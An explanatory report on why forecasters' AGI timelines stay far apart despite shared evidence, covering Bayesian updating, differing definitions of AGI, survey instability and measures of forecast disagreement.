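# Why disagreement over AGI timelines survives exposure to shared evidence

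## What an AGI timeline is and who disagrees

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is a hypothetical AI system that could do most or all human intellectual work at least as well as people do. Forecasters disagree about what exactly would count, but most agree that such a system would transform the economy and science, which is why so many people have tried to estimate when it will arrive. These estimates are called AGI timelines. In November 2026, published timelines ranged from 2027 to the middle of the century and beyond, even though the people who held them had largely read the same papers and heard one another's arguments.

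### Timelines as probability distributions

An AGI timeline is a probability distribution over the years in which AGI might first exist, with some probability left for the possibility that it never does. People usually quote it as a single year, normally the median, by which the forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived. Two people can both give 2040 as their median while one puts 3% on AGI before 2030 and the other puts 30% on it. They would probably disagree about much of what a government should do this year.

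In a November 2026 podcast interview, Patel's *Paul Christiano* (2026), Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave a 1 in 3 chance that, if nobody slows down, an AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. That estimate is compatible with a median of either 2028 or 2040. It also assumes that nobody slows down, and a pause by companies or governments would push back any timeline that makes this assumption.

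The distribution also includes the chance that AGI never arrives. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) asked a panel how likely it was that most panelists would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists. The median expert answered 80%, and the median year was 2050, assuming it happens. Someone who holds both views gives AGI a 40% chance by 2050, which is half of 80%. Their median without that assumption is therefore some years later.

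In this report, short-timeline forecasters are people who put most of their probability on AGI arriving before about 2035, and long-timeline forecasters are people whose median estimate falls after about 2040. Many people fall between these two groups.

### How evidence should move a forecast

Bayes' rule is the standard account of how a probability should change when new evidence comes in. It is simplest in odds, meaning the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false. A probability of 20% is 20 to 80, or odds of 1 to 4. The rule is then one multiplication:

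posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

A person's prior is the probability they give a claim before considering the evidence, and their posterior is the probability they give it afterwards. The likelihood ratio is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true, divided by its probability if the claim is false.

Suppose a forecaster gives a 20% probability to AGI existing by 2035, and an AI system then completes a difficult engineering project. She thinks such a success had a 60% chance of happening by now if AGI is coming by 2035, and a 30% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2, so her odds double from 1:4 to 1:2 and her probability rises from 20% to 33%. If she had thought the success equally probable either way, the ratio would have been 1 and she should have stayed at 20%, however impressive the project. Evidence is diagnostic between two claims when the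 likelihood ratio is far from 1.

The forecaster had to supply the 60% and the 30% herself, and the 20% too. Bayes' rule governs only what she does with them.

### Who makes the forecasts

Staff at AI labs tend to give the earliest dates. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, said in October 2026 that AGI could arrive within two to three years. In December 2025 he had thought it could be five to ten years away, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028* (2026). OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, went further in September at the launch of the company's GPT-6 Astra model, suggesting that people will look back and date the creation of AGI to about then. Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* (2026) reports his claim alongside doubts from outside researchers. People in these jobs see new models before anyone else, but they also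 raise money on the promise of those models, and Hassabis has acknowledged that he meant some of his urgent language to make governments and the public take the technology more seriously.

Independent forecasters study AGI timelines but don't build AI systems. The best known are at the AI Futures Project, a nonprofit that published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI systems automate AI research and superintelligence (AI far more capable than any person) soon follows. The group also includes Samotsvety, a team with an excellent forecasting record, and most regular users of Metaculus, a website that pools predictions. *Shrinking AGI timelines*, a review by the careers-advice charity 80,000 Hours, objects that this group is self-selected, because people who think AI will turn out to be a minor technology rarely spend years forecasting it.

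Katja Grace and colleagues surveyed a broader sample, thousands of academic researchers who had published AI papers, and their answers ranged from the next few years to centuries ahead. These researchers understand the technology, but specializing in one kind of algorithm doesn't prepare them well to predict the progress of a whole field. 80,000 Hours notes that in 2022 they expected AI to be able to write simple Python code in around 2027. AI could do this by 2024 at the latest.

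Superforecasters are generalists who have proved accurate in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political and economic questions that resolve fairly soon. In 2022 they gave late dates for AGI, and they are still known for doing so. But by the spring of 2026, the median superforecaster on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave a slightly earlier year than the median expert.

Sceptics of current methods can hold any of these jobs. They doubt that more of the same training will get today's language models to AGI, or they think the famous charts overstate how far the models have come. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer and technologist Ramez Naam argues that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI handling much shorter tasks in real work than the benchmark charts imply, and that the gap is growing. But he also calls many of the forecasters' past predictions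 "stunningly accurate".

*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compared several groups' forecasts with 18 months of progress. Superforecasters and the general public underestimated progress most, and AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were a little too optimistic, and what they expected in six months tended to take six to 18 months. The result favors Todd's own position, since he argued in 2025 that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, although he rates his own forecasts as too slow. A bigger limitation is that the exercise covers near-term progress, and nobody has a track record on forecasting AGI itself.

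### One position at each end

On November 27, 2026, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, a conversation between Daniel Kokotajlo, executive director of the AI Futures Project, and Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Kokotajlo thinks it slightly more likely than not that AI companies will fully automate AI research in 2027, and he expects progress to speed up greatly after that unless the companies hold back. His forecast is on the early side even among people alarmed about AI. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time* (2026), puts the probability of full automation in 2027 below 50%, "but not so far under".

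Erdil's median for full automation is 2040, which is only at the edge of the long-timeline region, and many forecasters give later dates. But he has thought about the same arguments as closely as anyone, and he works for the company whose chief executive is talking about 2028 or 2029.

The two men's dates may not refer to the same milestone, since automating AI research is narrower than automating work in general. Patel identifies a question that allows a direct comparison. It asks how likely it is that, before 2029, an intelligence explosion (a feedback loop in which AI systems improve AI systems) produces AI more competent than any human expert. Kokotajlo says over 50%, and Erdil says 10 to 20%. Erdil says the crux is whether automated AI researchers could keep finding large efficiency gains with a fixed amount of computing power and a roughly fixed amount of data. He thinks there is too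 little evidence to be very confident that they could.

Erdil's 20% is odds of 1 to 4, so evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 would bring him to even odds, about where Kokotajlo's range starts. From 10%, or 1 to 9, it would take a ratio of 9. That is a substantial disagreement, but it sounds smaller than "2027 against 2040", and Patel remarks that the two agreed on a lot more than he had expected. Erdil's median of 2040 is also another example of how much a median can leave out, since he gives up to a one-in-five chance of an upheaval within about three years.

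### What METR's time horizon measures

Both sides often cite one measurement, the time horizon, which METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, introduced in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). METR pays skilled professionals to complete tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and times them. AI agents then attempt the same tasks, and for each agent METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the time the task takes a person. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the curve crosses 50%, and the 80% horizon, which is shorter, is where it crosses 80%. An agent with a two-hour horizon at 50% has a roughly even chance of completing a task that takes a person two hours. This does not mean that the agent works for two hours (it is usually several times faster), or that it could take over half of an experienced employee's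 two-hour jobs, because the tasks are self-contained, most have answers that a computer can check, and the people METR timed came to them without background knowledge. Since May 2026, METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* has carried a warning that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current task suite, Time Horizon 1.1. A figure such as "20 hours" from that suite therefore shows little more than that the agent's horizon is long.

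METR has since added much longer tasks and some open-ended ones, in an update published on November 20, 2026 (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, 2026). Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, relays a report in The Information that recent models can complete tasks that take a human about a work week, and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. Results on the open-ended tasks were much weaker. In one, described in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models had to design new AI evaluations, and METR's staff judged none of the designs useful.

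### Shared evidence and separate forecasts

A short-timeline forecaster can accurately quote the first half of that update, and a sceptic can accurately quote the second. Much of the other evidence is just as open to different readings. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimated that the share of two-to-four-hour research tasks the company's agents completed on their own rose from 23% in March to 46% in October. Some readers will notice the doubling, and others that agents still fail more than half the time.

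The arguments, like the data, are public. *Why there's so much disagreement about the timeline for advanced AI* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) sets out most of them for a general audience. People who expect AGI soon argue that AI systems keep reaching top scores on benchmarks and completing longer tasks, that companies can afford far larger training runs before 2030, and that automating AI research might be enough to bring the remaining progress. People who expect it later argue that benchmarks cover the skills that are easiest to test, that things a toddler can do remain hard for machines, that a shortage of computing power might stop an intelligence explosion, and that scientific discovery takes more than clever reasoning. Serious AGI forecasters have encountered all of these arguments, usually many times.

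Some evidence is not public. In early November METR reported on 11 weeks that four of its researchers had spent inside Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. They concluded that AI development there was going very roughly twice as fast as in earlier years, mostly because of help from AI. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic redacted the most important evidence, calling it proprietary. So "shared evidence" here means published results and arguments, which people at both ends can read and mostly have read. It leaves out redacted data, unreleased models, and whatever people learn from daily use of the systems but cannot easily put into words. Private evidence may explain some of the gap, but it can hardly explain all of it, since Erdil works inside a leading laboratory and Kokotajlo does not.

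Persistent disagreement alone does not prove that anyone is irrational. Two people can apply Bayes' rule correctly to every published result and still end up far apart, because they started from different priors or disagree about how likely each result was under each view. After METR's Anthropic report, for example, many readers shortened their timelines a good deal. Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), made only minor changes because he had expected a report of that kind and had already made his large changes. A forecaster who explains away every unwelcome result will also barely move, and distinguishing that person from Mowshowitz would require knowing what each had expected before the report came out.

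## When forecasters mean different things by AGI

Two forecasters who weigh the evidence in the same way may still give different dates for AGI because they use the term for different events. Some people use it for a program that passes a set of tests, and others for a technology that changes the growth rate of the economy. Part of the gap between published timelines therefore comes from different definitions, and it helps to remove that part before asking who has misread the evidence.

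### A test for verbal disputes

Philosophers call a dispute verbal when the parties agree about the facts and differ only over the words. Chalmers, in *Verbal Disputes*, borrows an example from William James in which a man walks around a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps the trunk between them. Some onlookers argue about whether the man goes round the squirrel. They have nothing left to argue about once they see that he does if "going round" means being north of the squirrel, then east, south and west of it, but not if it means being in front of the squirrel, then beside it, then behind it.

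Chalmers calls a dispute verbal when it arises wholly because the parties disagree about what some expression means, and partly verbal when they also disagree about something else. People are often bad at defining their own terms, so he offers a test that doesn't rely on definitions. The parties stop using the disputed word and try to state some part of their disagreement without it. If they can, at least some of the dispute is about the world; otherwise, it is usually just about the word. When the parties do have definitions, he suggests giving each definition its own label (AGI-1 and AGI-2, for example) and asking whether they still disagree about either one.

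Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree about more than the definition of AGI. When Patel asked about an intelligence explosion before 2029, a question that doesn't depend on the word "AGI", their answers were still far apart. By contrast, suppose one person says AGI is already here because models pass graduate exams, and another says it is decades away because no robot can fix a sink. They may agree completely about what current models and robots can do, and only mean different things by "AGI".

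### Four standards and four dates

Some people define AGI by a list of tests. The widely cited AGI question on Metaculus requires a system to meet four conditions. 80,000 Hours considers this definition too strict because it includes general robotic abilities, which lag behind the rest of AI and which a system wouldn't need for remote work or most help with science. It also considers the definition too loose because it includes nothing about carrying out long projects or having new scientific insights, so a model could meet it and still be unable to do most remote jobs.

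Other forecasters ask when AI will take over a single occupation. The AI Futures Project has a milestone for programming, the "automated coder", and a more demanding one for research, the "superhuman AI researcher". *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) describes the research milestone as roughly the point at which a company would rather rely on AI researchers alone than on a team of the world's best human researchers working without AI. A system could reach that point and still perform poorly in other occupations, such as law.

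The expert panel run by the Forecasting Research Institute uses a broader standard that covers all non-physical work. A commercially available system has to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of its useful non-physical tasks. Running the system must also cost no more than five times as much as the equivalent human labor. Someone who expects the ability in 2035 but expects it to exceed that cost limit until 2040 should therefore answer 2040. A footnote on the same page defines the milestone differently, as beating "top human performance" on the vast majority of non-physical work tasks, and doesn't mention cost. The panel also forecasts when most of its members will *agree* that AGI exists, so a panelist who expects colleagues to be slow to acknowledge it should give a later date.

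Erdil used an economic standard in an earlier debate on timelines, asking when GDP growth would exceed 5% a year, about twice the usual US rate, for several years running. This avoids arguments about what intelligence is, but the date depends on regulation, construction and how quickly firms adopt new technology, as well as on AI.

A forecaster can give a different date for each definition of AGI without contradicting herself. She might expect AI to pass any fixed set of tests by 2028, because companies can train for them, and to replace AI researchers in 2032, because a computer can check much of their work. She might expect it to match professionals in every office job in 2038, but expect 5% economic growth only in 2048, because factories and power stations take time to build. A reporter could accurately give any of these years as her AGI date.

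Real forecasters make the same kind of distinction. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, the blogger Scott Alexander defines AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and his median forecast for it is 2034. He separately estimates the delay before AI actually does half of those jobs, giving a 50% chance that it will be under ten years. Simply adding the two medians gives about 2044.

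Forecasters who define AGI by different milestones can also disagree about how much time separates those milestones. Lifland and colleagues expect a superhuman AI researcher to arrive in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down, and they give a 35 to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. They think automated researchers would quickly develop the remaining capabilities, so which of the two milestones is called AGI matters little to them, though it matters a great deal to someone who expects each kind of work to be a separate problem. Agreeing on a definition would prevent misunderstandings but would not settle this factual disagreement.

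### Tasks and occupations in the AI Impacts surveys

In October 2023, Katja Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI venues about two differently defined milestones, and reported the results in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*. Some respondents estimated when "high-level machine intelligence" would be feasible, meaning that "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". Others estimated when "full automation of labor" would be feasible, meaning that machines could do the same for every occupation. The survey told both groups to consider feasibility rather than adoption, and to ignore work in which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury.

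An occupation is more or less a bundle of tasks, so machines that can do every task should be able to do every occupation, or come very close. Yet the combined forecasts gave a 50% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2047 and of full automation of labor by 2116. The gap was larger in 2022, when the years were 2060 and 2164.

The gap persists in the next edition, which AI Impacts, the group that runs the surveys, published in September 2026 and announced in *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers*. According to Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), a Hungarian news report on the survey, the researchers answered in December 2024 and put the 50% dates at 2042 for all tasks and 2098 for all occupations, 56 years apart. Only about 10% of the people invited responded, and researchers at the leading AI companies were probably underrepresented because those companies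 now publish less. Neither limitation explains the gap, since both questions went to the same pool of researchers.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know what does explain it. They note that only the question about tasks told people to assume that science would continue without major disruption. Before estimating when full automation of labor would arrive, respondents also had to estimate when four particular jobs, including surgeon, would be automated, and then think of an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. That probably made them think of the hardest cases. 80,000 Hours suggests that some respondents imagined people still working in a few jobs, such as the priesthood, even though machines could do every task better. The instruction to ignore the advantages of being human should have ruled this out, but people filling in a long survey may have skimmed it.

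Some researchers probably mean different things by the two phrases, but the typical researcher doesn't seem to have a settled date that either question reveals. AI Impacts gave different versions of its questions to random subsets of respondents. With groups this large, the people asked about tasks should have held much the same views, on average, as the people asked about occupations. Had the first group been asked about occupations instead, its answers would presumably have been decades later too. This inference comes from comparing groups, not from observing individuals contradict themselves.

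A second experiment in the survey makes the instability clearer. Half the respondents estimated how many years it would take for a milestone to have a 10%, 50% or 90% chance of having happened. The other half estimated the chance that it would happen within a fixed number of years. For high-level machine intelligence, the first group reached a 50% chance after 17 years and the second after 34. Both groups had read the same definition, so a difference in meaning can't explain the gap. Many respondents must have been working out an answer on the spot, and the form of the question influenced their answers.

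These choices affect what the public hears about expert opinion. Adamczewski (2024), in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, reanalyzed the 2023 data and found that the media had reported the forecast for tasks far more often than the one for occupations. The claim that "experts expect AGI by 2047" reflects only the forecast for tasks. When he pooled the two questions and took the median respondent, the 50% date was 2073. Pooling may not be right, though, since an average of two unstable answers may not be anyone's considered view.

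### Whether GPT-6 Astra is AGI

The dispute over GPT-6 Astra is a harder case, because it concerns a system that people can use. Brockman claims that people will date the creation of AGI to about the time of Astra's launch, which is partly a prediction about how they will use the term. Outside researchers doubted his claim. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) reports that the best AI systems now complete AI research tasks that take human experts hours to days, but that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging tasks that experienced researchers can finish. Both sides can accept these findings and still disagree about whether Astra is AGI.

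Forecasters can share a loose definition of AGI and still mean different things by it. In the first nine days of October, Cybernews surveyed 103 researchers who had worked on AI papers, and gave them a definition: a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person, including tasks it was not trained for. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), a Romanian report on the survey, says that 22.3% thought such a system already existed and another 24.3% expected one within two years, while 3.9% thought nobody could ever build one. The sample is small, and 5.9% also said that superintelligence already exists, so some of the answers may have been careless. But respondents also had to decide for themselves whether "a wide range" meant, say, half of intellectual work or nearly all of it.

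A stricter definition comes much closer to settling whether Astra is AGI. The Forecasting Research Institute's standard covers every mainly non-physical occupation, so one clear failure is enough to rule a system out. AI research is such an occupation, and OpenAI estimated that in October its agents completed only 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own. Those tasks may not be typical of the job, but that figure is hard to reconcile with outperforming a very good researcher on 90% of it. Astra isn't AGI by this standard. Brockman could accept that and reply that the panel's standard is too strict, which would be a dispute about what to call AGI.

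Agreeing on a definition of AGI would settle whether Astra qualifies today, but the two sides may still disagree about how far a system that narrowly fails is from one that passes. An optimist might regard the failures as gaps that another year of training will close. In the Cybernews survey, though, 52.4% of researchers thought that reaching AGI would take a fundamental breakthrough.

Chalmers points out that a verbal question also has practical consequences when a law or contract depends on it, or when a word carries strong associations, as "terrorism" does. "AGI" carries strong associations too, and a company that persuades investors it has built AGI may gain a lot even if nobody has learned anything new about the model.

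### Moving goalposts

People who think AI is advancing quickly often accuse sceptics of moving the goalposts: naming an achievement that would show real intelligence, then demanding a harder one when a machine manages it. The accusation is partly justified. Suppose a sceptic says in advance that a system has an 80% chance of passing a certain test if AGI is near, and a 20% chance if it isn't. The likelihood ratio is 4, so if a system passes, the sceptic should multiply their odds on AGI being near by that amount, and they are refusing to update if they decide afterwards that the test was never important.

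The sceptic can reply that a system may pass a test without having the ability the test was supposed to indicate. IBM's Deep Blue beat the world chess champion in 1997, but it could only play chess. 80,000 Hours makes the same kind of complaint about the Metaculus conditions, although it regards AGI before 2030 as a realistic possibility. Alexander, whose median forecast is fairly early, thinks AI is already "smart" enough for most knowledge work, in the sense that it can answer hard physics questions, but is still confused and prone to making things up.

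The reply is reasonable if the sceptic has learned how the system passed, for example that its training data contained very similar questions. The evidence is then "passed after practising on similar questions", which may have a likelihood ratio much closer to 1. But sceptics sometimes overlook that if a system without general intelligence can pass the test through practice, earlier systems may have failed only because they lacked practice. Their failures were then weaker evidence against AGI than they seemed, and a sceptic who used to cite them should now be somewhat less confident.

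Enthusiasts can also lower the standard for AGI as a predicted date approaches. 80,000 Hours lists the AI company leaders' definition of AGI as "unclear", which makes this easy for them to do. Someone who predicted that AI would do all remote work by 2026, and who now counts a high benchmark score as AGI, has made the same mistake as a sceptic who keeps raising the standard.

### How much disagreement a fixed definition leaves

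The 2023 survey gives a rough idea of how much definitions contribute to the disagreement. According to the raw figures in Adamczewski, among respondents who named years, the median answer for a 50% chance was 20 years for all tasks and 70 years for all occupations, a difference of 50 years. But answers also varied widely among researchers who had read the same definition. For the question about tasks, they ranged from 7 years at the 15th percentile to 50 years at the 85th, a gap of 43 years.

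The probabilities were just as far apart. Respondents at the 15th percentile gave a 4% chance that machines would be able to do every task within 20 years, and those at the 85th gave 75%. These are odds of 1 to 24 and 3 to 1, so moving someone from the lower figure to the higher one would take evidence with a likelihood ratio of 72. Some of this spread probably comes from the same instability that appeared when AI Impacts changed the form of the question, because many respondents had not thought about it for long.

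Kokotajlo and Erdil had thought about the subject for years, and neither a vague definition nor a hurried answer can easily explain the gap between their answers to Patel's question. That gap is smaller than the one in the survey, however, and it comes from only two people answering a different question.

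## How far apart the forecasts are

Forecasters who agree on a definition of AGI still give different dates. The usual measure of this disagreement, the difference between their medians, is a poor one because two forecasts can distribute most of their probability the same way and still have medians decades apart.

### Medians and overlap

Take two invented forecasters who define AGI in the same way: S, who expects it fairly soon, and L, who expects it later.

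| | 2027–2030 | 2031–2040 | 2041–2060 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| S | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.15 | 0.15 |
| L | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.35 | 0.40 |

S puts a 40% probability on AGI arriving by the end of 2030 and another 30% on the decade after that. If that 30% is spread evenly, her cumulative probability reaches 50% a third of the way through the decade, so her median is 2034. L puts only 25% on AGI arriving by the end of 2040 and another 35% on the following 20 years. Spreading that 35% evenly gives him a median of 2055, about 21 years later than hers.

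A simple alternative is to compare the probabilities they give to AGI by a fixed date. The gap is 35 percentage points for the end of 2030 (40% against 5%), 45 for 2040 (70% against 25%) and 25 for 2060 (85% against 60%). Anyone planning around a deadline needs such a figure, but the size of the gap depends on the date chosen.

Total variation distance takes account of every bin. It is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two forecasts:

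½ × (0.35 + 0.10 + 0.20 + 0.25) = 0.45

The sum is halved because any probability S adds to one bin must come from another, so each difference is counted twice. A distance of 0 means the forecasts are identical, and 1 means they put no probability in the same bin. The overlap is 1 minus the distance, here 0.55, which is also the sum of the smaller figure in each column. So S and L agree on where to put 55% of their probability. The distance also equals the largest gap between their probabilities for any yes-or-no question about these bins, here the question about 2040.

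A small change in a forecast can move its median a long way. Suppose L moves 10 percentage points from 2041–2060 to "later or never". His median moves to the end of 2060, nearly 27 years after S's, but the total variation distance between the two forecasts is still 0.45. If he moves one more point, his median falls in the "later or never" bin, which has no dates.

Total variation distance has its own weaknesses, because it ignores how far apart the bins are and depends on how wide they are. If one person is certain of 2034 and another is certain of 2036, the distance between their forecasts is 1 with one-year bins and 0 with the four bins above. The two-year gap between their medians describes that disagreement much better.

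### Why "never" rules out an average date

A mean date is worse than a median because "never" isn't a year. Treating "never" as infinitely far away makes the mean infinite and the variance undefined, even if its probability is only one in a thousand. Substituting a year such as 3000 makes the mean depend on an arbitrary choice. A forecaster who gives "never" a 10% probability could change the substitute from 3000 to 10,000 and make the mean 700 years later without changing any belief about AI.

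A mean arrival date that leaves out "never" assumes AGI arrives, which can hide the main disagreement. Two people might both get a mean of 2045 this way, even though one thinks AGI is 95% likely to arrive eventually and the other thinks it is 20% likely. A median date exists if the chance of eventual arrival is at least 50%. Probabilities by a fixed date and total variation distance can always be calculated, because "never" counts as one more possible outcome.

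### Uncertainty within people and differences between them

If S and L average their forecasts, they get a 47.5% chance of AGI by the end of 2040. The uncertainty in that figure comes partly from their disagreement and partly from each forecaster's own uncertainty. The law of total variance separates the two. A yes-or-no event with probability *p* has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*), so the variance of the averaged forecast is 0.475 × 0.525, or about 0.249. S's own variance is 0.210 and L's is 0.188, which average 0.199. The remaining 0.051 comes from the difference between their forecasts. About 80% of the variance is their own uncertainty, and 20% is disagreement. If S had said 95% and L 5%, disagreement would have accounted for 81%.

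*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) makes the same kind of split for forecasts from 339 experts. They were on the panel that the Forecasting Research Institute later asked about AGI. Across all the questions that let experts express uncertainty, 49% of the variation was uncertainty within individuals and 51% was difference between them. These questions covered topics such as electricity use and sales of AI-discovered drugs, so the split for AGI dates may be less even.

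Some of the differences were large. The panel estimated how likely AI was to solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. A quarter of the experts said 81% or more, and another quarter said 30% or less. On a yes-or-no question, total variation distance is the difference between the two probabilities, so anyone in the top quarter was at least 0.51 from anyone in the bottom quarter, which is further apart than S and L.

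### The panel's dates for AGI

The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel about AGI between April 20 and May 11, 2026. The median expert gave an 80% chance of AGI before 2100. On the assumption that it arrives, the median expert gave a median year of 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Superforecasters also gave an 80% chance, with a median year of 2047.

The institute took the median of the experts' answers for each quartile, so the 26 years between the outer quartiles measure how unsure a typical expert is rather than how far apart the experts are.

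All three dates assume that the panel will recognize AGI this century. Multiplying the probabilities by 0.8 removes that assumption and gives a 20% chance by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065. For the overall probability to reach 50%, the probability under the assumption must reach 0.5/0.8, or 62.5%, which is halfway between the 50% for 2050 and the 75% for 2065. Removing the assumption therefore moves the median from 2050 to about 2057 without any new information about AI.

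This is only an approximation, because multiplying the median answers to two questions doesn't necessarily give the median of each person's own product. For example, three experts might give AGI a 60%, 80% and 95% chance of arriving this century and, if it does, a 50%, 20% and 90% chance, respectively, of arriving by 2050. The medians are 80% and 50%, which multiply to 40%. But the experts' own overall chances for 2050 are 30%, 16% and about 86%, with a median of 30%. The 2057 date is the forecast of a hypothetical expert who gave the median answer to every part of the question.

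### Metaculus and the AI Futures Project

Other well-known forecasts are much earlier. When 80,000 Hours charted forecasts on Metaculus, the average was about five years until a system would pass four tests, including one of robotic ability.

Kokotajlo, of the AI Futures Project, had a median forecast of 2030 in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. He gave a 28% chance that it would arrive before the current US presidential term ends in January 2029, 35% for the next term and 13% for the one after that, or 76% in total by January 2037. The panel's median expert gives 20% by 2039, so the two forecasts for that year are at least 56 points apart, a wider gap than between S and L on any date.

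The definitions explain some of this gap, but probably not most of it. Kokotajlo requires more ability than the panel does, which should make his date later. But the panel's AGI has to be affordable, and most of the panelists have to agree that it exists, which should make their date later.

The forecasts also make different assumptions. The panel's published year assumes that AGI arrives. Since the summer of 2026, the AI Futures Project's dates have assumed that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. Before that, its members hadn't settled whether to allow for deliberate delays. Dropping either group's assumption would make its date later.

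### The case for broad timelines

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that most people should hold "broad timelines" rather than choose between short and long ones. Broad timelines give serious weight both to AI transforming the world within a few years and to its taking several decades. His main reason is that well-informed people disagree too much for anyone to be confident in a narrow range of years. A person who is confident has to think their peers are very unlikely to see the question more clearly, but a true peer should see it more clearly about half the time.

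Ord adds that many forecasters who are famous for a single date already have broad distributions. In Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026, the most likely single year was 2028, but he gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then, and his 80% interval ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. In 2023 he, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace people in 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians differed greatly, but Ord points out that their curves had the same basic shape and overlapped a good deal.

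His own forecast is for when AI could take over the world if its goals conflicted with ours and is also doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. His median is 2038, and his 80% interval runs from three to 100 years away.

Ord suspects that people often argue because they are describing different parts of similar distributions. S, for example, could warn of a 40% chance of AGI by 2030, or she could say that it will probably take longer. Both statements are true of her forecast, but an audience that heard only one would misunderstand it.

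But forecasters with broad distributions can still disagree. S and L both have broad distributions, and their probabilities of AGI by 2040 are still 45 percentage points apart. They could agree by both adopting the average of their two forecasts, for instance, which has a median at about the start of 2043. Ord's point about well-informed peers is a reason to do something like that, but the fact that both are already unsure isn't.

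Several people who replied to Ord accepted most of this and objected to other parts of his argument. One forecaster gave a 25% chance that AI research would be fully automated within two and a half years, and 50% within five. He thought most people should still concentrate on short timelines, because those futures are more dangerous and work aimed at them now can achieve more. He also said that deferring to other experts made his distribution only a little wider and its median a little later. He usually publishes figures closer to his view before deferring, so that forecasters don't copy one another. If many forecasters do this, their published forecasts differ somewhat more than their actual views do.

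Another objection was that Ord's threshold is too vague. He had given several examples of a transformed world, including one in which AI could take over and one in which half of all people are permanently unemployable, and these could happen years apart. Ord accepted that, but replied that precise forecasts can depend on details that hardly matter to someone preparing for dangerous AI. A forecast about 99% of remote jobs, for example, may depend on whether the law still requires a person in the last 1%. Even so, a forecast like his may be wide partly because of doubt about what would count as a transformed world.

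When others asked how to explain a distribution to friends who don't think in probabilities, Ord suggested saying that leading forecasters can't rule out transformative AI before 2030 and think it will probably come before 2040. This summary is easy to understand, but its second half doesn't match the view of the panel's median expert, who gives AGI only about a 20% chance of arriving by 2039.

### A misreported question in the panel's first wave

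Comparisons like these depend on what the forecasters were asked. In the panel's first wave, in the summer of 2025, Murphy and colleagues described slow, moderate and rapid AI progress by 2030. In the rapid scenario, AI outcompetes any human software engineer and does years of research in days or weeks. Their paper originally reported that the average expert saw a 23% chance of this scenario. But the experts had instead estimated what percentage of panelists would, at the end of 2030, choose each scenario as the best match for what had happened.

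Suppose a panelist thinks rapid progress is 20% likely. She expects 90% of her colleagues to choose "rapid" if it happens and 10% to choose it if it doesn't. On average, she should expect a share of 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 10%, or 26%. But she might reasonably enter 10%, the share she thinks most likely, or she might misread the question and enter 20%, her own probability of rapid progress. At least one superforecaster on the panel later said he had misread it.

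The institute corrected both the paper and its announcement of the panel, *Introducing LEAP*. Both now say the average expert expects 23% of panelists to choose "rapid". The new wording describes the question accurately, but nobody can tell which question each panelist thought they were answering. Half the answers were between 10% and 30%, and some of that spread may come from different readings of the question.

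The institute had wanted a forecast it could score in 2030, when people may still disagree about how fast progress has been. The paper covers the panel's first three waves, and the fault affects only one of its 18 questions, though that question was one of the few about AI progress in general. The 2026 question about AGI does ask for a probability, so it avoids this particular mistake.

### Disagreement about AI and about the economy

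People who define AGI by its effect on growth or jobs may agree about the technology but give different dates because they disagree about economics. *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* (Karger, Kuusela and colleagues, 2026), a working paper from the Federal Reserve Bank of Chicago, tried to separate the two kinds of disagreement. The sample included 69 economists, who estimated how likely slow, moderate and rapid AI progress were by 2030. They then forecast GDP growth and other outcomes, both overall and assuming each scenario in turn. Disagreement about AI would lead economists to give the scenarios different probabilities, while disagreement about economics would lead them to forecast different growth for the same scenario.

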